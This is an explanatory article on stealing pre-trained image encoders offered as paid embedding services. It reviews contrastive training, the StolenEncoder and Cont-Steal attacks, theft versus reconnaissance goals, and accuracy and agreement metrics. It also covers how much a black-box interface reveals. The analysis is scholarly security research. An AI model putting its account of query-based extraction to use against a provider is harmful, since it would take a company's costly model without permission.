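# Stealing Pre-trained Image Encoders: What an Attacker Wants, Sees and Knows

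## Image encoders, embedding services and model stealing

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding is useful because it places the picture relative to others, though a person can't learn much from any single number in it. A good encoder puts two photographs of dogs close together and a photograph of a truck farther away, so a very simple program can then sort the pictures using only their embeddings.

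Training a good encoder takes a lot of images and computing time, so some companies train one, keep it on their own servers and charge customers for each image they submit. In model stealing, an attacker tries to copy such an encoder by sending it images and learning from its outputs. The attacker has only the access that any paying customer has.

### Training an encoder without labels

In supervised learning, the older way to train an image network, people label every training image and the network learns to predict the labels. Labelling is slow and expensive. Self-supervised learning avoids it by training the network on an artificial task whose correct answers a computer can generate from the images themselves. In contrastive learning, the type most relevant here, the task is to recognise which two altered images come from the same original.

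SimCLR is the standard example. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built it from four parts, and one training step uses them in order. The program draws a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered versions of each by cropping a random patch and resizing it, distorting the colours and adding blur. Such alterations are called augmentations, and the altered versions are views. The encoder $f$ then turns each of the $2N$ views into an embedding $h$, which for a ResNet-50 (a common fifty-layer network) has 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head $g$, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$, with 128 numbers by default. Finally a loss function scores how well the vectors $z$ pair up. For a view $i$ and its partner $j$ from the same image, the loss is

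$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ equals 1 when $k$ differs from $i$ and 0 otherwise, which excludes the comparison of a view with itself. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a small $\tau$ makes the loss depend mostly on the few views nearest to $i$. The numerator measures how close view $i$ is to its true partner, and the denominator adds up its closeness to the partner and to the $2(N-1)$ negatives, which are the views of other images.

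The fraction is treated as the probability of picking the right partner. The default batch of 4,096 images gives 8,191 candidates, so an encoder that made them all equally similar would produce a fraction of 1/8,191 and a loss of about 9. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to reduce the average loss over all pairs, taken in both orders.

The choice of augmentations affects what the encoder learns. Patches cut from one photograph tend to share the same mix of colours, so a network that sees only crops can match them by colour and ignore the objects. Chen and colleagues prevented this by distorting the colours. Raising the distortion from one-eighth to full strength increased accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same change slightly reduced the accuracy of a network trained with labels.

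Developers usually discard the projection head after training. Chen and colleagues found that the embedding before the head served later tasks better than the vector after it, by more than ten percentage points. They argue that the head learns to drop information a later task might need, because the loss rewards vectors that stay the same when the crop or colours change. To test this, they rotated images during training and trained a small network to recover the rotation. It succeeded 67.6% of the time from the embedding and 25.6% of the time from the head's output, where guessing would give 25%. A provider who discards the head therefore sells the vector that retains more information about the image.

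Three other training methods recur in the experiments on stealing. MoCo (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*) keeps a contrastive loss but draws its negatives from a queue of earlier embeddings, computed by a slowly updated second encoder, so it can use many negatives without a large batch. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) uses no negatives and trains a network to predict the output of a slow-moving average of itself. SimSiam (Chen and He, 2020, *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*) drops the moving average too. Both views pass through one encoder, and a small predictor transforms one side's output. Training treats the other side as a constant, which keeps the encoder from giving every image the same vector.

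### What the customer buys

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sort photographs of machine parts into sound and scratched, and has a few hundred photographs labelled by its staff. It sends the photographs to the provider, keeps the labels, and gets back one embedding per photograph. On its own computer, it then trains a downstream classifier, a small model that predicts the label from the embedding and is often a single linear layer. When a new part comes off the line, the manufacturer sends its photograph to the provider and feeds the returned embedding to the classifier. The encoder doesn't change, so other customers can use it for X-rays or road signs.

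Accuracy depends on the task. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings from their largest encoder and reached 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes, but only 48.4% on Birdsnap, where the classes are bird species. Their best-known result with scarce labels was 85.8% on ImageNet with 1% of the labels (counting an answer as right if the true class is among the top five), but to get it they adjusted the weights of the whole encoder. A customer of a query service can't do this because the provider keeps the weights.

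Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, call this arrangement encoder as a service and contrast it with the older business of selling access to a finished classifier. In the older arrangement, the customer sends only the images it wants classified, and the provider's system returns a label or a score for each class. A customer of an encoder service also sends its training images, chooses its own classes and owns the resulting classifier. But the classifier needs an embedding from the provider for every new image, so the customer keeps paying for as long as it uses the classifier.

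Such services were fairly new when researchers began attacking them. Liu and colleagues could test one paid image service, Clarifai's General Embedding encoder. The large cloud companies now routinely sell image embeddings. Amazon added a model that handles text, documents, images, video and audio to its Bedrock platform in October 2025, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025). Customers can choose vectors of 3,072, 1,024, 384 or 256 numbers, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings Unifies Text, Image, Video and Audio Search* (2025). Google's documentation page *Gemini Embedding 2 model* lists a similar range of inputs, with vectors of 128 to 3,072 numbers.

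Most of the stealing experiments used encoders of the SimCLR generation, which are much smaller than the models behind these products. Google, for example, built its service on Gemini, its general-purpose multimodal model, according to the announcement *Gemini Embedding 2*. An attacker can still attempt the same attack, because the interface still takes an image and returns a vector. But success against a ResNet from 2020 is weak evidence that the attack would work against a Gemini-based encoder.

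### Who steals, and why

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition of model stealing that the field still uses. An adversary with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but has no prior knowledge of its parameters or training data. The adversary tries to duplicate what the model does. The paper calls this model extraction, a term used interchangeably with model stealing. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines the attack in nearly the same words, and lists separately the attempt to work out a model's internal design, such as its layer structure.

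Encoder stealing involves a provider, its customers and an attacker who looks like a customer. The provider trains the target encoder on its pre-training dataset and answers queries for a fee. An ordinary customer sends images for its own task. The attacker sends images from an unlabelled collection, called the surrogate dataset, and uses the returned embeddings to train a surrogate encoder. The attacker may want this copy to get the target's performance without paying for it (theft), or to study the target's behaviour and prepare further attacks (reconnaissance).

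An encoder is valuable partly because it is expensive to train. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours, or roughly 256,000 processor-hours. Not every encoder costs this much, and papers on stealing encoders sometimes cite weaker examples. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) cites SimCLR's use of 128 TPU cores (Google's chips for machine learning) as a sign of how demanding the training is. But Chen and colleagues, who developed SimCLR, needed only about an hour and a half on those cores to train a ResNet-50 for 100 passes over ImageNet. Even the 1,000 passes behind their headline results would take that network something like 15 hours, so the final run at this scale needs only modest machine time.

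Sha and colleagues are more convincing about the other requirements they name: data, expert knowledge and many failed trials before a run that works. Data in particular can be impossible for an attacker to obtain. One version of MoCo was trained on 940 million public Instagram images, and a provider may hold private collections that nobody else can assemble at any price.

An encoder is also worth more to a thief than a single-task classifier such as a spam filter, because the thief can use the copy to build classifiers for any number of tasks and stop paying for queries on all of them. Liu and colleagues add that the thief could sell the copy as a rival service. They also mention that a provider may keep an encoder secret for fear of misuse, such as making deepfakes, a precaution that theft would defeat.

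### From classifiers to encoders

The research began with much simpler targets. In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, let users upload data, train a model on it and query the result over the web. The services returned precise confidence scores along with their labels, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that these scores gave the models away. Their clearest case is logistic regression, a classifier that turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a probability

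$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights and $\beta$ is a constant. An attacker who sees $p$ can compute $\log(p/(1-p))$, which equals $w \cdot x + \beta$. Each query therefore yields one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model.

The team copied a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. The team had trained the target models in its own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's. Attacks that used only labels, without confidence scores, still reproduced the target on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

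This kind of algebra is harder to apply to an image encoder. A ResNet-50 has about 24 million parameters, and attacks on encoders train a second network to give the same answers instead of solving for them. No one published such an attack on encoders trained by self-supervision until January 2022, when two groups did, each presenting its work as the first. Liu and colleagues, at Duke University, concentrated on keeping the number of queries low and on realistic targets. Besides encoders they had trained themselves, they attacked a Google encoder, OpenAI's CLIP and the Clarifai service. Sha and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA research centre in Germany, named their attack Cont-Steal. They worked with encoders trained by SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam, and concluded that an encoder is easier to copy than a classifier built on top of it.

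In May 2022, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues published *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. They compared several ways of training the copy and examined five existing defences, all designed for classifiers. They judged that none could be adapted to encoders without substantial new work, partly because some rely on labels, which an encoder doesn't produce.

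In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider a provider who deliberately distorts the embeddings it returns. They train a network to undo the distortion before the attacker starts copying the encoder, as an add-on to existing attacks. In their review of the field, they single out two encoder attacks, StolenEncoder and Cont-Steal, both more than three years old by then.

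## Theft and reconnaissance: two goals and how each is measured

An attacker who wants to stop paying for embeddings needs a copy that performs as well as the original, but the copy doesn't have to confuse the same images. That similarity matters a great deal to an attacker who plans to fool the original, because they will test their attacks on the copy first, and an attack that works on a copy with different weaknesses may fail on the original.

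Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, named these two motives theft and reconnaissance and tied each to a measurable quantity. They were writing about classifiers, but an encoder returns no class labels to count. Researchers who later stole encoders therefore had to adapt the measurements, and not all did so in the same way.

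### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Write $T(x)$ for the scores that a target classifier gives to each class for an image $x$, and $S(x)$ for the scores from the attacker's copy. The operation $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. The task accuracy of the copy is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_A}\left[\arg\max S(x) = y\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{D}_A$ is the distribution of labelled images that make up the task. The target doesn't appear in this formula. A thief wants the number to match or exceed the target's own accuracy, and Jagielski and colleagues consider this the easiest goal in their scheme, since the copy doesn't have to reproduce any mistakes.

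Fidelity compares the copy with the target:

$$\Pr_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\arg\max S(x) = \arg\max T(x)\right]$$

This measure does not use the correct label. If the target calls a cat a dog, the copy must also call it a dog. The general definition allows any measure of similarity between the two outputs, but the team used only this one, which they call label agreement.

Attackers who copy a model for reconnaissance need fidelity, and the right distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$ for measuring it depends on the attack they are preparing. To make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a model err, they need the copy to agree with the target on altered images. To work out whether a particular image was in the training data (membership inference), they need agreement on natural images, including unusual ones.

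Functional equivalence is stricter. It requires $S(x) = T(x)$ for every possible input $x$, including inputs unlike any real data, so it guarantees a fidelity of 1 on any distribution. It is the most demanding form of reconnaissance. Such a copy would also satisfy a thief, but theft doesn't require it.

Even functional equivalence doesn't give the attacker the target's actual weights. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and the constant going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two versions, and so can at best find one of many networks that compute the same function.

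Finding any member of the family can take a very large number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues proved this by constructing networks with $3k$ units in their hidden layer that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If each input value has $p$ possible levels, that fraction is at most $p^{-k}$, and in the worst case the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to $p^k$ to find one of those inputs. Ordinary images have 256 levels per colour value, so with $k = 4$, a network with only 12 hidden units can require about 4.3 billion queries.

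These are artificial worst cases, and the same team did recover functionally equivalent copies of small trained networks with one hidden layer by solving for the weights, though this required outputs at 64-bit precision. They also proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has both sets of weights, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. So for a deep image encoder, a claim of success has to rest on accuracy or fidelity over a sample of images.

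### Adapting the definitions to encoders

Several groups adopted this pairing of goals and measures unchanged. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) treats "accuracy-based" and "theft-motivated" as synonyms, and likewise "fidelity-based" and "reconnaissance-motivated". *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting such attacks, writes the two goals as formulas over the same test distribution. Theft maximises the probability that the copy is right, while reconnaissance maximises the probability that it agrees with the target.

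*Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) extended this pairing to models that return embeddings. A graph neural network works on linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and can return an embedding for each one. Shen and colleagues describe reconnaissance as copying the target's behaviour faithfully, so the copy may make the same wrong predictions. They report accuracy and fidelity for every attack. In one attack on a target that returned embeddings of items in the Pubmed dataset, the copy reached an accuracy of 0.877 and a fidelity of 0.906. Xinlei He and Yang Zhang, who both worked on this paper, later worked on Cont-Steal.

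To apply either measure to an image encoder, the experimenter has to add a downstream classifier on top. Let $f_t$ and $f_s$ be the target and surrogate encoders, and let $g_t$ and $g_s$ be classifiers trained separately on their embeddings for the same labelled task. On $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the downstream accuracies of target and surrogate are

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_t(f_t(x_i)) = y_i], \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_s(f_s(x_i)) = y_i]$$

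and their agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_t(f_t(x_i)) = g_s(f_s(x_i))]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. All three numbers describe an encoder together with a classifier on one task, so a different task or a different type of classifier can change them.

Sha and colleagues kept the names theft and reconnaissance in the first version of the Cont-Steal paper, from 2022. Reconnaissance meant building a surrogate that agrees closely with the target on any input and can help with other attacks. In the 2023 version, they call the two goals "theft and utility" instead. The theft attacker still wants performance similar to the target's, while the utility attacker wants a surrogate that "behaves normally on different downstream tasks" and that also copies the target's behaviour faithfully and helps with further attacks.

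The new wording blurs the distinction between theft and reconnaissance. Behaving normally on different tasks presumably means classifying well on them, which a thief's copy already does. A copy could do this without sharing any of the target's mistakes, so the definition doesn't require faithful copying. The 2023 version adds to the confusion by saying that accuracy measures the surrogate's "utility" and agreement measures its similarity to the target. Taken literally, this would mean that accuracy measures both goals and agreement measures neither. The confusion does limited harm because Sha and colleagues still report agreement alongside accuracy, so a reader can use the numbers and ignore the label.

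Liu and colleagues set two goals for StolenEncoder. The surrogate should maintain the target's functionality, which they define as supporting downstream classifiers as accurate as the target's, and the attack should need few queries. The first goal is theft, while the second would matter just as much to an attacker whose aim is reconnaissance. The paper reports target accuracy, surrogate accuracy and the number of queries, but not agreement.

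They train the surrogate to return nearly the same vectors as the target, reasoning that if two encoders return similar vectors for any input, classifiers built on them will have similar accuracy. That is sensible, and similar vectors would also bring high agreement. But their metrics can't show whether the training achieved this, because similar accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors, or the classifiers' mistakes, are similar.

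Reporting habits still differed in 2025. Ren and colleagues list adversarial examples, membership inference and backdoors among the dangers of a stolen encoder, all of which belong to reconnaissance. Yet to show how well a defence works, they cite a fall in downstream accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports both accuracy and fidelity.

### How far accuracy and agreement can differ

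If a paper reports only the accuracies $a$ and $b$, a reader can still work out the range in which agreement must lie:

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

The lower limit comes from counting the images that both classifiers get right. If the target is right on a share $a$ of the test set and the surrogate on a share $b$, with $a+b>1$, then both are right, and therefore agree, on at least a share $a+b-1$. They may disagree on all the other images, provided the task has at least three classes, so that two wrong answers can differ.

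Two classifiers necessarily disagree on every image that exactly one of them gets right. The share of such images is at least the gap between their accuracies, $|a-b|$, so agreement is at most $1-|a-b|$. Agreement reaches this limit only if the weaker classifier is never right where the stronger one is wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer whenever both fail.

Suppose the target and surrogate classifiers both have an accuracy of 0.8 on 100 test images. If they misclassify the same 20 images and give the same wrong answer each time, their agreement is 1.0. If they misclassify two separate sets of 20, they agree only on the remaining 60, and their agreement is 0.6. Both surrogates are equally good for theft because they are equally accurate. For reconnaissance, the second is nearly useless for predicting the target's errors, since it correctly classifies all 20 images that the target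 gets wrong.

Applying the limits to the published StolenEncoder results shows how much remains undetermined. In these tests, Liu and colleagues trained the target encoder on CIFAR-10 and the surrogate on 2,500 ImageNet images. The accuracies are the ones they reported, and the limits are calculated from the formula.

| Downstream task | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
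|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.90% | 97.95% | 95.85% | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.44% | 90.34% | 79.78% | 99.10% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 80.67% | 79.43% | 60.10% | 98.76% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.63% | 77.04% | 36.67% | 82.59% |

On MNIST, the surrogate and the target must agree on nearly all images, because both are almost always right. On the traffic signs, the surrogate's accuracy is within about a point of the target's, so the theft succeeds, but these accuracies would still allow the two to disagree on anywhere from one image in eighty to two in five.

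The exception is SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street photographs, where the surrogate beats the target by more than 17 points. This exceeds what a thief needs, but it also means the two classifiers must disagree on at least 17.4% of the test images, however faithfully the surrogate behaves on the rest. Liu and colleagues guess that SVHN resembles the ImageNet pictures used for stealing more than it resembles the target's own training images, so the surrogate learned features better suited to digits. The surrogate was also a larger network, with 34 layers against the target's 18, which may have helped. The surrogate also beat the target on SVHN for the other two encoders they trained themselves, reaching 125% and 129% of the target's accuracy.

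Jagielski and colleagues had pointed out this conflict for any imperfect target. Each time the surrogate gets an image right that the target gets wrong, its accuracy goes up and its fidelity goes down.

### Why the two measures usually rise together

Sha and colleagues found hardly any such conflict. They plotted accuracy against agreement for their surrogates, fitted a straight line and got

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.940 \times \text{agreement}$$

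They concluded that agreement can also measure an attack's success. If that were true in every case, reporting one of the two numbers would be enough.

Much of the relationship is arithmetic. The surrogate agrees with the target when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. It is accurate when both are right or when it alone is right. Subtracting one from the other cancels the images that both get right:

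$$A - b = (\text{share with the same wrong answer}) - (\text{share where only the surrogate is right})$$

Both terms on the right concern only images that the target misclassifies, so neither can exceed $1-a$. If the target is 95% accurate, agreement and surrogate accuracy therefore differ by at most five points, regardless of what the surrogate has learned about the target's errors.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran each of four attacks twice against an image classifier with 94.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, once using its full list of class probabilities and once using only its labels. The eight copies ranged from about 34% to 80% in accuracy, and each copy's fidelity was within 1.5 points of its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the target's accuracy was only 76.38%, which left more room for the two measures to differ. The best copy there had an accuracy of 60.36% and a fidelity of 64.90%. The 4.54-point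 excess must come from shared mistakes, so the copy reproduced at least about a fifth of the target's errors. The exact share can't be calculated from these two measures alone.

A line fitted through good and bad copies together will also look convincing because bad copies score badly on every measure. It is little help in comparing two equally accurate copies, as an attacker preparing further attacks would want to do.

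The SVHN case is a useful test of the line. By the formula, a surrogate with 77.04% accuracy should agree with its target on 82.0% of images, just below the highest possible agreement of 82.6%. So the line could hold only if the surrogate were right almost everywhere the target was right and gave the same wrong answer as the target on nearly every image that both got wrong. That is possible but would be very surprising. Liu and colleagues didn't measure agreement, so the actual figure is unknown.

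High agreement can also arise without any stealing. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, studied whether people and neural networks err on the same pictures, and began by working out how much overlap to expect by chance. If two independent observers have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

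of the images. For two observers at 0.8 this comes to 0.68. The authors then rescale the observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ so that chance counts as 0 and perfect overlap as 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

An overlap of 80% gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.375. The measure can't be applied directly to stolen encoders because it counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ, whereas agreement requires the same class. But agreement needs to be corrected for chance just as much.

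Chance is also too low a baseline. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet and found that, whatever their architecture, they tended to fail on the same pictures, more consistently than people did. None of these networks was a stolen copy of another, so similar training data and methods apparently produce similar mistakes.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in a stealing experiment. Their target was a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. As a baseline, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with its ordinary labels and no queries to the target. On a top-five version of the two measures, this network scored 92.45% for accuracy and 93.93% for fidelity to the target. Training the same network on the target's answers raised fidelity by only 0.71 percentage points, to 94.64%.

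For reconnaissance, then, the informative comparison is between the surrogate and an independent encoder of about the same accuracy. A more direct measure would be how often the surrogate gives the same wrong answer as the target on images the target gets wrong. This would keep images that all the encoders get right from inflating the score.

### When a copy's embeddings are rotated

Two encoders can place images in exactly the same positions relative to one another and still return vectors that look nothing alike. Comparing the two encoders' embeddings number by number, without downstream classifiers, could therefore miss this similarity.

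In a simple example, each embedding has only two numbers. The target encoder maps a photograph of a dog to $(3, 1)$ and one of a truck to $(1, 3)$. A linear classifier subtracts the second number from the first and labels the image "dog" if the result is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The dog scores 2 and the truck −2, so the classifier labels both correctly.

Suppose a surrogate returns the same embeddings rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The dog lands at $(-1, 3)$ and the truck at $(-3, 1)$. Measured directly, this is a poor copy, because the surrogate's dog lies about 4.5 units from the target's dog, while the target's dog and truck are only 2.8 units apart. But a classifier trained on the surrogate's embeddings can add the two numbers where the original classifier subtracted them, and the scores are again 2 and −2.

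The same holds for any rotation in any number of dimensions. If $Q$ is a rotation, $h$ an embedding and $w$ the weights of a linear classifier, then $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$. So every linear classifier on the target's embeddings has a counterpart on the surrogate's that gives the same scores. A rotated surrogate is therefore a complete success for a thief who will train new classifiers or sell embeddings to new customers. It is also good for rehearsing attacks on the target encoder, because a rotation preserves distances, so a change to an image moves both encoders' embeddings by the same distance.

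The surrogate fails as a drop-in replacement because it is incompatible with a classifier already trained on the target's embeddings, though neither is faulty. If a customer feeds the surrogate's embeddings to that classifier, the subtraction rule gives −4 for both the dog and the truck, so the classifier labels both as trucks.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey ways of comparing networks that allow for such cases. One of them, called orthogonal Procrustes, first looks for the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of embeddings as close together as possible and then measures what distance remains:

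$$\min_{Q}\; \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F$$

Each row of $R$ and $R'$ is one image's embedding from one of the encoders, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In the example with the dog and the truck, the remaining distance is zero.

Researchers disagree about which differences between embeddings a comparison should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues describe an argument for ignoring any reversible linear change, including stretching some directions and squeezing others, because the next layer of a network could undo it. The objection is that nearly any two encoders would then count as identical when there are fewer test images than numbers per embedding. A ResNet-50 returns 2,048 numbers, so a comparison over 1,000 images would have this problem.

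The same question arises, less visibly, with downstream classifiers. Sha and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of each encoder. Liu and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, which can also correct for nonlinear distortions. This makes their test more forgiving, and part of the accuracy it measures may come from the classifier.

### Noise from separate training

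Training a separate classifier for each encoder accounts for rotation, but it makes agreement less reliable. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, so two runs on the same data produce classifiers that disagree on some images. Some of the disagreement between a target and a surrogate may therefore come from these choices rather than from flaws in the copy.

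Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect for whole classifiers. They had a target label a set of Fashion-MNIST images, then trained ten copies on those labels, each with different random choices. On the ordinary test images, the copies agreed with one another 93.4% of the time. When they fixed the starting weights and the image order, leaving graphics processors' arithmetic as the only source of variation, agreement rose to just 93.7%. They conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not get beyond roughly 93.4% fidelity by training a copy.

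That figure comes from one dataset, on which the models were about 90% accurate. In another of the team's experiments, on SVHN, a copy reached 97.61% fidelity to a target that was 97.36% accurate. Noise matters most for images near the border between two classes, and an easy task has few such images. The team also found that fidelity is easiest to achieve on the most typical examples of each class.

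The effect is much larger on unusual images. The ten Fashion-MNIST copies agreed only 67.1% of the time on adversarial examples and 60.2% on images of random noise. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that high agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that models tend to differ more on unfamiliar ones. Agreement on a standard test set is therefore weak evidence that a copy matches its target on "any input", as the original definition of reconnaissance requires. An attacker who plans to use altered images should measure agreement on such images.

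Encoder experiments probably suffer less from this noise when the downstream classifier is one linear layer. The usual training loss for such a layer has no separate local minima, so two thorough runs should produce nearly the same classifier even from different starting points. This is no longer guaranteed when the classifier has hidden layers. In both cases, an experimenter can measure the noise with little computation by training two classifiers on the target's own embeddings with different random seeds and recording how often they agree. If they agree on 96% of the test images, a surrogate that scores 95% is about as close to the target as this method can detect.

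The experimenter could also avoid the second round of training by applying the target's classifier to both encoders' embeddings. Rotation would then distort the result again. In the example with the dog and the truck, the measured agreement would be 50% even though the surrogate had lost no information. If the two encoders return vectors with the same number of dimensions, the experimenter could avoid both problems by using the Procrustes method to rotate the surrogate's embeddings into alignment with the target's before applying the target's classifier.

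## Black-box access: what the attacker sees and how much an embedding reveals

With black-box access, an attacker sends the provider an image $x$ and gets back the target encoder's embedding, $f_t(x)$. After $n$ queries, they have $n$ pairs of images and embeddings. They can send any image the service accepts, including random noise or a photograph with one pixel changed, and can use earlier embeddings to choose the next image.

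The attacker doesn't see the encoder's weights, the outputs of its inner layers, the pre-training dataset or the gradients, which measure how much the embedding would change if a weight or a pixel changed slightly. An attacker could estimate the gradients for the pixels by changing one colour value at a time and comparing the embeddings. But a full estimate for one picture of 224 by 224 pixels would take 150,529 queries, one for the original and one for each of its 150,528 colour values. Computing gradients on a surrogate takes no queries, which is one reason to train a surrogate before preparing adversarial examples.

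Access is separate from knowledge. An attacker may learn the target's architecture from a company announcement and still have only black-box access. Sha et al. and Liu et al. both treat such knowledge as an additional assumption and vary it between experiments. Other researchers use "black-box" more loosely. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a paper on text encoders, describes a 2023 theft of sentence encoders through a "black-box" interface that might also reveal the model's family and possibly its training datasets.

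### Unstated assumptions

The experiments also generally assume that the provider returns the numbers its encoder computed, without rounding them or adding noise, and that the same image gets the same embedding every time. Researchers rarely state these assumptions. The attack by Liu and colleagues relies heavily on repeatable embeddings because it sends each surrogate image once, stores the embedding and trains against the stored copy for 100 passes through the data. If the provider switched to a retrained encoder halfway through the queries, the two halves of the stored data could differ like the rotated embeddings in the dog-and-truck example, leaving the surrogate with no consistent function to learn.

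This assumption is fairly safe, because honest customers need repeatable embeddings too. A shop that embedded a million product photographs last year can compare a new photograph with them only if the encoder is still the same. If a provider changed the encoder without warning, it would disrupt the attack but also break its customers' search systems and classifiers.

The assumption about the number of queries is more doubtful. Liu and colleagues set no cap in their threat model, and Dziedzic and colleagues sent up to 250,000 queries. *Embedding Inference Attack* states explicitly that the attacker in a 2025 attack on commercial text-embedding models had unrestricted access to the interface. The copies preserved most of the originals' search performance.

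Finally, the experiments assume that the provider doesn't check who is asking or what the images are for.

### Labels, probabilities and embeddings

An interface that returns only a class label can reveal much less than one that returns an embedding. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the general rule that an answer with $l$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 l$ bits of information. If the provider puts a ten-class classifier on top of its encoder and returns only the winning class, each answer therefore carries at most about 3.3 bits. An answer made of real numbers, such as an embedding, can carry as many bits as its number format holds.

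| Answer to one query | Most it can carry, with 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|
| Label, one of ten classes | 3.3 bits |
| Ten class probabilities | 288 bits |
| Embedding of 512 numbers | 16,384 bits |
| Embedding of 2,048 numbers | 65,536 bits |

The ten probabilities count as nine numbers because they must add up to 1. All these figures are upper limits, and an attacker learns far less about the encoder than they suggest. The numbers in an embedding are partly redundant, and much of the information they carry is about the picture. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding. Recovering inputs this way is a danger to customers whose stored embeddings are leaked, but it doesn't help a model thief, who already has the images they sent.

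The classifier's last layer gives a better explanation of why embeddings are more useful to the thief. A linear classifier turns an embedding $h$ of 512 numbers into ten scores, $s = Wh + b$, and then into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{s_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to all ten scores leaves every probability unchanged, so the probabilities determine at most nine independent combinations of the 512 numbers. The embedding can move in at least 503 independent directions without changing the probabilities.

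The dog-and-truck classifier, which subtracts the second number from the first, is a small example of this. The dog at $(3, 1)$ scores 2, and so does an image at $(5, 3)$. An attacker who receives embeddings can see that the encoder maps the two images to different points. One who receives probabilities gets the same result for both, and one who receives only labels also can't tell how far either image lies from the border between the classes.

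Sha and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, added a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and trained surrogates to reproduce the target's labels, probabilities or embeddings. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, agreement with the target reached 0.785 for surrogates trained on embeddings and 0.712 for those trained on labels. With SVHN's house-number images as queries, it reached 0.507 with embeddings and 0.192 with labels. Two classifiers guessing at random among ten classes would agree on about 0.1 of the images, so the labels from SVHN queries were almost no use for copying the target.

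The clearest published comparison of probabilities with embeddings uses queries from STL10, a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The surrogate reached an accuracy of 0.359 from probabilities and 0.500 from embeddings. The nine independent numbers in each probability answer were a poor substitute for the embedding, even with fairly similar pictures.

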